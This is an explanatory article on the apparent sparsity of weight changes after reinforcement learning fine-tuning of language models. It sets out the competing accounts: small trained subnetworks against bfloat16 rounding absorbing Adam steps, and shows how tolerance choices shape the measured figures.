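# Numerical Precision and the Apparent Sparsity of Weight Changes in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning

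## What was found about reinforcement learning and weight changes?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to adapt a large language model after its initial training on text. It can change the model's behaviour a great deal. For example, a model that failed most competition mathematics problems may solve many of them afterwards. Yet most of the model's stored numbers are usually the same before and after. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign drew attention to this in May 2025, and other groups have argued over the cause ever since. The dispute is partly about learning and partly about arithmetic, because the files developers store models in cannot record very small changes.

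### How training changes weights

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). Most of them sit in large matrices. Training nudges the weights over and over. Each time, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, scores the result with a loss function and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved. An optimizer then turns the gradient into an actual change. The simplest optimizer follows the rule

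θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ stands for all the weights after step t, gₜ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, the factor that scales every step. Most language-model training uses Adam instead, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step so that its size depends little on the size of the gradient. One turn of this cycle is an optimizer step. A run may take hundreds or thousands of them, and now and then the program saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint.

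Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a weight can take only certain values, and anything in between is rounded to a neighbouring one. Developers commonly publish models in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format, but during training they often keep a second, much finer copy of the weights in 32-bit float32.

After the long first phase of training, pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce given example answers. In reinforcement learning it typically produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses in nearly the same form:

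SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with the answer y taken from the examples

Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y sampled from the model

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, E is an average, and A is the advantage, which measures how well the answer scored compared with other answers to the same prompt. Training is called on-policy when it uses samples from the current model. When a program can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics or coding, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

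Three algorithms appear often in this research. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers from the model and limits how far any one update can shift their probabilities. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt and rates each answer against the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on a fixed collection of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred, and samples no new answers during training.

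### The measurements

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, took ten pairs of public checkpoints, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, and counted the weights that had stayed the same. They defined update sparsity as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after, n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If three weights out of ten change, the sparsity is 0.7, or 70%. In practice they treated two stored values as equal when these differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. The word "sparse" describes only the change. The finished model is as full of non-zero weights as it was at the start.

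| Algorithm | Model after training | Weights unchanged | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | no |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | no |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | yes |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | yes |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% | no |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | no |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% | no |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | yes |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | no |
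| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | 77.0% | yes |

Across the ten reinforcement learning runs, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights appeared unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found that only 6% to 15% were unchanged in each of three supervised fine-tuning stages. The most striking case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without a supervised stage first, for more than 8,000 steps, yet 86.0% of the weights appeared unchanged. All ten runs used full fine-tuning, which lets the optimizer change every weight, and none had a loss term that rewards keeping weights unchanged.

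Although most weights stayed the same, about 1.5 billion of the Tulu model's 8 billion weights changed. Only four of the table's ten rows come from on-policy algorithms. ORPO, KTO and SimPO are relatives of DPO that learn from existing judgments of answers, and some researchers would not call any of these reinforcement learning. Any explanation of the pattern therefore has to cover methods in which the model never samples an answer during training.

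Later counts also show more weights unchanged after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though the percentages vary. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used newer checkpoints and a counting rule suited to bfloat16, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning modifies fewer weights. The same pattern appears in on-policy distillation, which doesn't train on rewards. A student model writes answers and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every word, which gives it far more information than a right-or-wrong score. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports 83.0% of weights unchanged for one such run, against 26.6% for supervised training on fixed data in a matched comparison.

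Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across the layers, and that nearly every matrix had a similar proportion of unchanged weights. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, a small set that rescales signals between layers, which hardly changed. The team also measured the rank of the changes. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, and a low-rank change repeats a few patterns across the whole matrix. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources, allows only low-rank changes. In the four models the team examined, the changes were close to full rank, with an average between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

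That finding rules out a simple low-dimensional account of the changes, but it is weaker evidence for a special set of weights than it might seem. If a random fifth of a large matrix's entries are random numbers and the rest are zero, the matrix will almost certainly have full rank too. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every training algorithm they compared, including supervised ones.

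### The small-subnetwork interpretation

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork (the weights that differ after training) and leaves the rest effectively inert. They conjectured that training only this subnetwork would produce nearly the same model, and their experiments with DPO and PRIME supported this.

They also examined 21 checkpoints from a single run of PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that rewards intermediate steps of a solution as well as the final answer. About 20% of the weights formed the final subnetwork. Another 8% had changed during training but returned to their starting values, and the remaining 72%, by their account, were never updated. On average, only 7% of the weights differed between consecutive checkpoints. Sparsity relative to the starting model fell as training went on, then levelled off near 80%, which they took as a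 sign that longer training would not change every weight.

The evidence counts against several commonly suspected causes of this sparsity. Many reinforcement learning recipes penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and many also clip large gradients. In a comparison using GRPO, these made almost no difference, with sparsity at 69.8% with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning cannot be the reason either, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped that step and its weight changes were still sparse.

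The researchers attributed the sparsity to training on data close to what the model would produce anyway. If the model already gives an answer high probability, learning from it should require little adjustment. Their best evidence comes from cases that separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. When they ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had generated itself, 91.2% of its weights stayed unchanged. By contrast, DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left fewer than 8% unchanged.

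This is a good argument against tying sparsity to the label "reinforcement learning", but a weaker one that the data are the cause, because the public models they compared came from different recipes. They acknowledged that fully controlled experiments were beyond their means and that several factors might interact. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, later ran a more controlled test with distillation, keeping the training pipeline fixed and changing only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, between 85.3% and 89.6% of weights stayed the same, and at 5 × 10⁻⁵ between 51.9% and 60.0% did. The source of the text mattered much less, and teacher-written text gave changes at least as sparse as student-written text in every matched comparison. Their students had at most 1.5 billion weights and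 the task was not reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to the models in the table. Still, it makes closeness of the data hard to accept as the main cause without a check on the learning rate.

### Three readings of the same numbers

The strongest objection to the subnetwork account is that training changes nearly all the weights and rounding hides most of the changes. Shenfeld and colleagues came to this view while testing whether sparsity, among other quantities, predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. They repeated their bfloat16 training in float32 and got models with identical performance and no sparsity in the weight changes. They describe the experiment briefly and give no percentages, but the result counts against the subnetwork account because weights that receive no update should stay unchanged in any format. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding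 and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients during training and found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same from one step to the next.

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the changes look sparse, but they dispute that the untouched weights had zero gradients. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity went away. They still think that the location of the changes that survive rounding reflects a real bias in training. Across five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, the visible changes overlapped more often than chance would predict. In their "Three-Gate Theory", each on-policy step keeps the model's output probabilities close to where they were. The structure of the pretrained matrices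 steers the step away from the principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of a matrix, and rounding then removes the very small changes in less favoured places. *Why RL Updates Look Sparse*, an abstract that presents the same theory, compares bfloat16 to a lens that amplifies the bias.

They also argue that precision alone cannot be responsible, since the training software they discuss keeps its optimizer states in float32. This is not decisive, because a float32 copy lets small steps add up during training, but saving the model in bfloat16 still rounds the total. The evidence about the location of the changes supports their case more strongly.

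The Illinois group, meanwhile, has continued to defend sparsity as a real feature of this kind of training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the simple rule given earlier. Accuracy was about as good or better, and only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights changed. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mechanism. For each weight i they compute the diagonal Fisher information Fᵢ, which measures how strongly the model's own output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight, and they prove a bound on the expected gradient gᵢ:

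|gᵢ| ≤ (scale of the training signal) × √Fᵢ

Weights with a small Fisher value Fᵢ therefore get small expected gradients, provided the training signal is not too large. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. A random 1% of weights would include 1% of them on average.

A small gradient can still change a weight, so the bound gives no reason to expect that 72% of weights never move. It supports a slightly different claim, that a minority of weights account for a large share of the learning. The float32 results are compatible with this claim because a count of changed weights treats a movement of one part in a million the same as a movement of one part in ten. The dense changes in float32 refute the claim that most weights stay still, but they do not show that all weights matter equally.

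### What "artifact" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from running together two questions: what did training do to the weights, and what differs between the stored models? Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, answered both for the same runs. In GRPO training of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, an average of 99.46% of the float32 weights changed from one update to the next, while 0.61% of their bfloat16 copies did. (These are per-step figures. They compare neighbouring points in training, whereas the table above gives end-to-end sparsity, from the start of fine-tuning to its finish, so the percentages should not be set side by side.)

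The number of weights that change in bfloat16 is the right measure for an engineer who has to send new weights to the machines that generate text. Hu and colleagues transmit only the changed values and rebuild the model at the other end bit for bit. But the same count can be badly misleading about which weights took part in learning. The PRIME analysis, for example, found that 72% of the weights looked the same in a series of bfloat16 checkpoints and concluded that training had never updated them.

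## When is a weight change too small for bfloat16 to record?

If training moves a bfloat16 weight by less than about half the distance to the next value the format allows, rounding returns it to its original value. This distance grows with the size of the weight, but Adam's steps are roughly the same size for all weights, so a step is more likely to change a small weight than a large one.

### The gaps between stored values

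The bfloat16 format works like scientific notation in base two. Of its 16 bits, one holds the sign, eight hold an exponent e, and seven hold a fraction f, a whole number from 0 to 127. Leaving aside zero and a few special codes, these bits stand for the number

w = ±(1 + f/128) × 2ᵉ

The exponent selects a range between two consecutive powers of two, and the fraction selects one of 128 evenly spaced values in that range. Since the range from 2ᵉ to 2ᵉ⁺¹ is 2ᵉ wide, the spacing between neighbouring values is

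spacing = 2ᵉ / 128 = 2ᵉ⁻⁷, for 2ᵉ ≤ |w| < 2ᵉ⁺¹

The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values doubles at every power of two, so it grows roughly in proportion to the weight. It is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. Zhu and colleagues put it at 0.39% to 0.78% of |w|.

Around each stored value lies its rounding cell, the interval of real numbers that all round to that value. The edges of the cell are the midpoints between the value and its two neighbours. Miahi and Belilovsky call an update Δw absorbed if it leaves the weight in the same cell:

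bf16(w + Δw) = bf16(w)

Here bf16(·) means rounding to the nearest bfloat16 value. When fine-tuning starts from a published bfloat16 model, every weight sits exactly on a stored value and has half a spacing to travel before it reaches an edge. A team at NVIDIA, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, give the resulting condition. The stored value stays the same as long as

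|Δw| < half the spacing = 2ᵉ⁻⁸

Here Δw may be one optimizer step or the total of several. Half the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's magnitude, or 0.195% to 0.391%. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the rule of thumb that rounding erases every update smaller than |w|/512 and, for some weights, updates of up to |w|/256.

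Exact powers of two are a small exception. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) points out that the stored value 1 has its nearest neighbour above at a distance of 2⁻⁷, but its nearest neighbour below at only 2⁻⁸. A weight at a power of two therefore needs only half as large a change to register when it moves towards zero as when it moves away. That smaller change is still 1/512 of the weight, so the rule of thumb holds.

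Other formats follow the same pattern with different numbers of fraction bits. Each extra bit halves the spacing.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing near 0.01 | Half the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

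(The FP8 row assumes that a power-of-two scale factor brings the weight into the format's normal range, since 0.01 is otherwise too small for full precision.)

bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32 and so covers nearly the same range of magnitudes, but its spacing is 65,536 times as wide. FP16, the older 16-bit format, has three more fraction bits and three fewer exponent bits. This makes it eight times finer than bfloat16, but its narrow range causes trouble in training. Very small gradients can vanish unless the program scales up the loss, and large numbers can overflow. Nazemi and colleagues ran into frequent overflows in early FP16 experiments on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

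A coarser format doesn't always hide more weight changes, because the half-spacing condition assumes that the weight starts exactly on a value the format can represent. A bfloat16 weight often falls between two FP8 values. FP8 drops four of bfloat16's seven fraction bits, so with a power-of-two scale, about one weight in sixteen lands exactly halfway between two FP8 values, where even a tiny change can alter which one it rounds to. In *Draw Once*, Wang and Wang (2026) counted such weights in nine published models and found that they made up 6.19% to 6.20% of each.

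### A worked example

A weight of about 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ (0.0078125) and 2⁻⁶ (0.015625), so e = −7 and the spacing is 2⁻¹⁴, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Half the spacing is 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than a step of 10⁻⁶, the learning rate that both Zhu's and Nazemi's groups used.

The bfloat16 value nearest to 0.01 is (1 + 36/128) × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.01000977. Its neighbours are 0.00994873 and 0.01007080, so numbers between 0.00997925 and 0.01004028 round to it. An upward step of 10⁻⁶ takes the weight to 0.01001077, only about a thirtieth of the way to the upper edge of that range, so it rounds back to 0.01000977. In float32, the same step is more than a thousand times the gap between adjacent values.

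Suppose the optimizer keeps a float32 copy of the weight and every step goes in the same direction. After 30 steps the copy has moved by 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, just short of the edge of the rounding cell, and the 31st step takes it across. The bfloat16 value then jumps by a full spacing, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, about twice as far as the float32 copy has moved. Without the float32 copy, rounding would return the weight to the middle of the cell after every step, so it would never change. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified this loss of small updates to rounding as the bottleneck in training that uses only 16-bit arithmetic.

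The same calculation for a smaller and a larger weight gives:

| Weight | Spacing | Half the spacing | Half the spacing as a share of the weight | Steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.38% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.31% | 31 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.44 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.24% | 245 |

A single step is too small to change any of the three weights in bfloat16. The largest weight is 100 times the smallest but needs a change 64 times as big to be recorded, because the spacing between bfloat16 values doubles at each power of two and stays constant in between.

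At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Miahi and Belilovsky used, the weight of 0.01 would need 11 steps in one direction. They estimate about 13 because they replace the exact half-spacing with a convenient threshold of |w|/256, which is the upper end of the half-spacing's range. The difference has little effect on their argument.

Weights in real models are often larger than 0.01. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, Nazemi and colleagues found a median magnitude of 0.025, with half of the weights between 0.012 and 0.045. At the median, half the spacing between adjacent representable values is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ in FP16, so a first step of 10⁻⁶ is too small for either format to record.

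### Why Adam's step is close to the learning rate

These examples took a step as large as the learning rate. In plain gradient descent that would be an odd assumption, because the step is η times the gradient, and a weight with a tiny gradient barely moves. Adam removes most of this dependence. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. The rule, which *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) sets out in a similar form, is

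mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Δwₜ = −η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old gradients fade from the two averages. Common values are 0.9 for β₁ and either 0.95 or 0.999 for β₂. The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero.

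If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would be too, and the step would stay the same. If the gradient has the same value g at every step, then m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the step has size η whether g is 0.001 or 10. The first step of a run also has size η, since each average then contains only one gradient. The step becomes smaller than η when gradients are much smaller than ε. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a gradient of 10⁻¹² would produce a step of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at their learning rate, but they expect such gradients to be rare.

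Many training programs use AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a chosen constant. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, this shrinkage removes one part in a hundred million of the weight, far less than the one part in 512 needed for bfloat16 to record a change.

#### An upper limit on the step

Adam can take steps larger than η, but there is a limit. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, when β₂ is greater than β₁ and there is no weight decay,

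|Δw| ≤ η√((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂))

The proof rewrites both averages as weighted sums over past gradients, m̂ = Σpᵢgᵢ and v̂ = Σqᵢgᵢ², where the pᵢ add up to 1 and so do the qᵢ. Because β₂ is greater than β₁, old gradients fade more slowly from v̂ than from m̂. The ratio qᵢ/pᵢ is therefore smallest for the newest gradient, and even there it is at least c = (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁). It follows that

v̂ ≥ c Σpᵢgᵢ² ≥ c(Σpᵢgᵢ)² = c m̂²

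The first inequality holds because qᵢ ≥ cpᵢ for each i. The second holds because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. Taking square roots gives the bound |m̂|/√v̂ ≤ 1/√c, and ε can only make the step smaller.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999 by default, so the limit is 10η. The limit falls to 1.41η when β₂ is 0.95, the value Miahi and Belilovsky list for the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models. A more careful calculation lowers these limits to 7.27η and 1.16η.

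A weight gets near the upper limit only if its gradients stay tiny for a long time and then suddenly become large. The average m̂ responds within a few steps, while v̂ still reflects the quiet period. Miahi and Belilovsky simulated an extreme case with β₂ = 0.999, where 100,000 near-zero gradients preceded a run of gradients equal to 1. The step peaked at 6.57η after 12 of the large gradients. Steps can exceed η because m̂ and v̂ weight past gradients differently, as a blog post, *Remark #2* (2026), explains. The original Adam paper suggests that steps stay below η because an average can't exceed the root of the average square, but this argument works only if both averages weight past gradients in the same way.

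#### Typical steps are smaller

Gradient noise usually makes steps smaller than η. Gradients are computed on small batches, so they vary from step to step and often change sign. Positive and negative gradients cancel in m̂, but v̂ averages their squares, which can't cancel. In the extreme case where a gradient alternates between +g and −g, with β₁ = 0.9, the step size settles at about 0.05η.

Miahi and Belilovsky take η as the typical step but say they have not measured it during training. Other work suggests η is too high for noisy gradients. *Ada2MS* (2026) derives a range for the root-mean-square step, from η√((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) for pure noise up to η for a perfectly steady gradient. With β₁ = 0.9, the lower end is 0.23η. *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?* (Su, 2025) reports about 0.2η in large-scale language-model training and 0.225η in a simulation of 10,000 weights with purely random gradients.

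The robot models give more direct evidence. Singh trained some of them with weights stored only in bfloat16, so every step started from the middle of a cell. In one model, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁴, only 12% of the weights were too large for a step of that size to change. Yet at every check during training, the step left at least 79% of the weights unchanged. Singh concludes that most steps were much smaller than the learning rate. Neither this result nor Su's figure comes from reinforcement learning (Singh's training was supervised), so the typical ratio of step size to learning rate there remains uncertain. Still, η seems more likely to overestimate the step than to underestimate it.

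### The critical weight size

From the middle of its cell, a weight needs a change of at most about |w|/256 to register. If the step is about η, the two are equal at

|w| ≈ 256η

This is the critical weight size. Bfloat16 will usually absorb a single step for weights well above it. For η = 10⁻⁶ it is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and for η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ it is 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. Miahi and Belilovsky compared the second figure with the weights of five language models:

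| Model | Share above 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Median weight size | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.6% | 0.0177 | 0.0218 | 0.0016 to 0.0557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 0.0121 | 0.0149 | 0.0011 to 0.0381 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96.2% | 0.0114 | 0.0145 | 0.0010 to 0.0374 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 95.3% | 0.0098 | 0.0157 | 0.0008 to 0.0369 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 0.0099 | 0.0124 | 0.0008 to 0.0320 |

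The median weights are 13 to 23 times the critical size, and 94.8% to 97.6% of all weights lie above it. Even an Adam step of 10η, which is 3 × 10⁻⁵ here, would be slightly too small to change a stored weight of 0.01. The critical size would rise to 7.7 × 10⁻³, still below the median weight of every model in the table. Dense gradients can therefore produce very few visible changes in a single step.

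By the same arithmetic, the critical size in FP16 is eight times that in bfloat16, or 6.1 × 10⁻³ at this learning rate. This is still below all five medians, so FP16 would also fail to record a typical first step for most weights. In float32 the critical size is about 50, hundreds of times larger than the 95th percentile of any model in the table, so a float32 comparison should detect practically every step of this size.

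The critical size is also proportional to the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵ it is 0.0026, still well below the medians, but at 10⁻⁴ it is 0.026, above all of them. The formula assumes Adam and doesn't apply to plain gradient descent, where the size of the step depends on the gradient.

The cut-off of 256η is approximate. Even if every step were exactly η and every weight started in the middle of its cell, the true cut-off would be a power of two between 256η and 512η, because the spacing is constant within each range. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, it would be 2⁻¹⁰, or 9.8 × 10⁻⁴. Singh uses the power-of-two cut-off. A step of 10⁻⁵ can't change a stored weight larger than 2⁻⁸, about 0.004, whereas 256η would put the cut-off at 0.0026. In the part of the robot model that produces actions, 88% of the weights are larger than 2⁻⁸.

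The size of the step matters more. If noise reduces the step to 0.2η, the critical size at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ falls from 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A burst of large gradients can briefly enlarge the step and raise the critical size.

A weight's position in its cell can also matter more than its size. After the first step, the float32 copy is no longer in the middle of the cell. In the worked example, the weight of 0.01 is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the edge after 30 steps, so one step of 10⁻⁶ is enough to change the stored value, even though the weight is almost 40 times the critical size for that learning rate. Few weights are this close to an edge at any one step because, according to Wang and Wang, a typical step at that learning rate covers only about a hundredth of a spacing.

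## How much does the measured sparsity depend on how it is counted?

The same two model files can give very different sparsity figures depending on the tolerance, the size below which researchers ignore a change. For Eurus 7B, a model trained with KTO, 96.0% of the weights count as unchanged at one tolerance and 71.8% at another. The figure also depends on which two versions of a model researchers compare, and counting changed weights has limits that no tolerance can remove.

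### Ignoring small differences

Mukherjee and colleagues chose their tolerance of 10⁻⁵ to allow for limited numerical precision, and noted that PyTorch uses the same default when it checks gradients. A gradient check needs some tolerance because two ways of computing a gradient rarely agree to the last digit. But a bfloat16 file holds exact values, so any difference between two files is a real difference in the stored weights.

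An appendix to the paper repeats the count with smaller tolerances:

| Algorithm | Model | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁶ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.1% | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Base | 91.4% | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
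| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Base | 86.5% | 79.6% | 79.5% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 76.4% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 53.2% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

At the smallest tolerance, 12% to 50% of the weights count as changed, whereas the paper's abstract gives 5% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is missing from the appendix, so its 86.0% rests on the wider tolerance alone. (The appendix also suggests a slip in the main results. The 86.5% for SimPO belongs to a model trained from Llama 3 Base, while the Instruct version, which the main table names, had 76.4% unchanged.)

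The error goes in one direction because two different bfloat16 values are always at least one spacing apart. For weights above 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002, the spacing is larger than 10⁻⁵, so the count includes every stored change. Between 0.001 and 0.002, the spacing is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still be counted as unchanged. Smaller weights can move by more than one stored value and still be counted as unchanged. The count would miss even a sign flip in a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶, because the change is only 8 × 10⁻⁶.

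With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the same problem affects only weights below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the last column is close to an exact comparison. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released models bit for bit and found that 76% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Tulu model were unchanged after DPO, which matches the table.

The tolerance matters most in models with many small weights that changed only slightly. In Eurus 7B, 24.2% of all weights changed by between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. These must be weights below about 0.002, and they make up 86% of the weights that changed. Other model families have fewer weights that small. The percentiles Miahi and Belilovsky report suggest that roughly 6% to 13% of the weights in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models are below 0.002. The four models with the largest drops in the table all descend from Mistral 7B. The two ORPO models do too, but they dropped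 by only three or four points, presumably because ORPO training changed their small weights by more than 10⁻⁵.

The paper's claim that training only the subnetwork gives nearly the same model as full training relies on a still wider tolerance. At 10⁻⁵, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 94.0% of the weights in the two models matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At 10⁻⁴, they called the two models 100% identical. But at that tolerance, any weight below 0.0156 can move by a spacing or more without counting as different, and the median weight of Qwen2.5-7B is only 0.0099. At their learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight would need 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move by 10⁻⁴. Much of the trained model might therefore also have matched the starting model at this tolerance. The finding that the two trained models score about equally well doesn't depend on the tolerance.

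Zhu and colleagues warn that a fixed tolerance can also understate sparsity. Their example is a pair of values, 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than 10⁻⁵ although both round to 1024 in bfloat16. The example is correct, but bfloat16 can't represent either value because its spacing just above 1024 is 8. This error could arise if someone applied the fixed tolerance to float32 weights to estimate how many bfloat16 values had changed. Between two bfloat16 checkpoints, a fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity.

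### A test suited to bfloat16

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that grows with the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 10⁻³ × max(|w|, |ŵ|)

where w and ŵ are the stored values before and after training. This looks like a tolerance of 0.1%, but for bfloat16 values it gives the same answer as comparing the bits. If the two values are identical, their difference is zero and they pass. If they differ, they are at least one spacing apart, and one spacing is never less than 1/256 of the larger value, or about 0.39%. That is almost four times the allowed difference, so they fail. (The argument leaves out the extremely small numbers for which bfloat16 loses precision, which are irrelevant here.) Any relative tolerance below 1/256 would give the same count.

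With this test they found the following:

| Starting model | Model after training | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-v2 | Reinforce++ | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO | 45.5% |
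| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code-1.5B | GRPO | 52.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | DAPO | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu and colleagues' own model | DAPO | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
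| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

(DAPO and Reinforce++ are further reinforcement learning algorithms of the same general kind as PPO and GRPO.)

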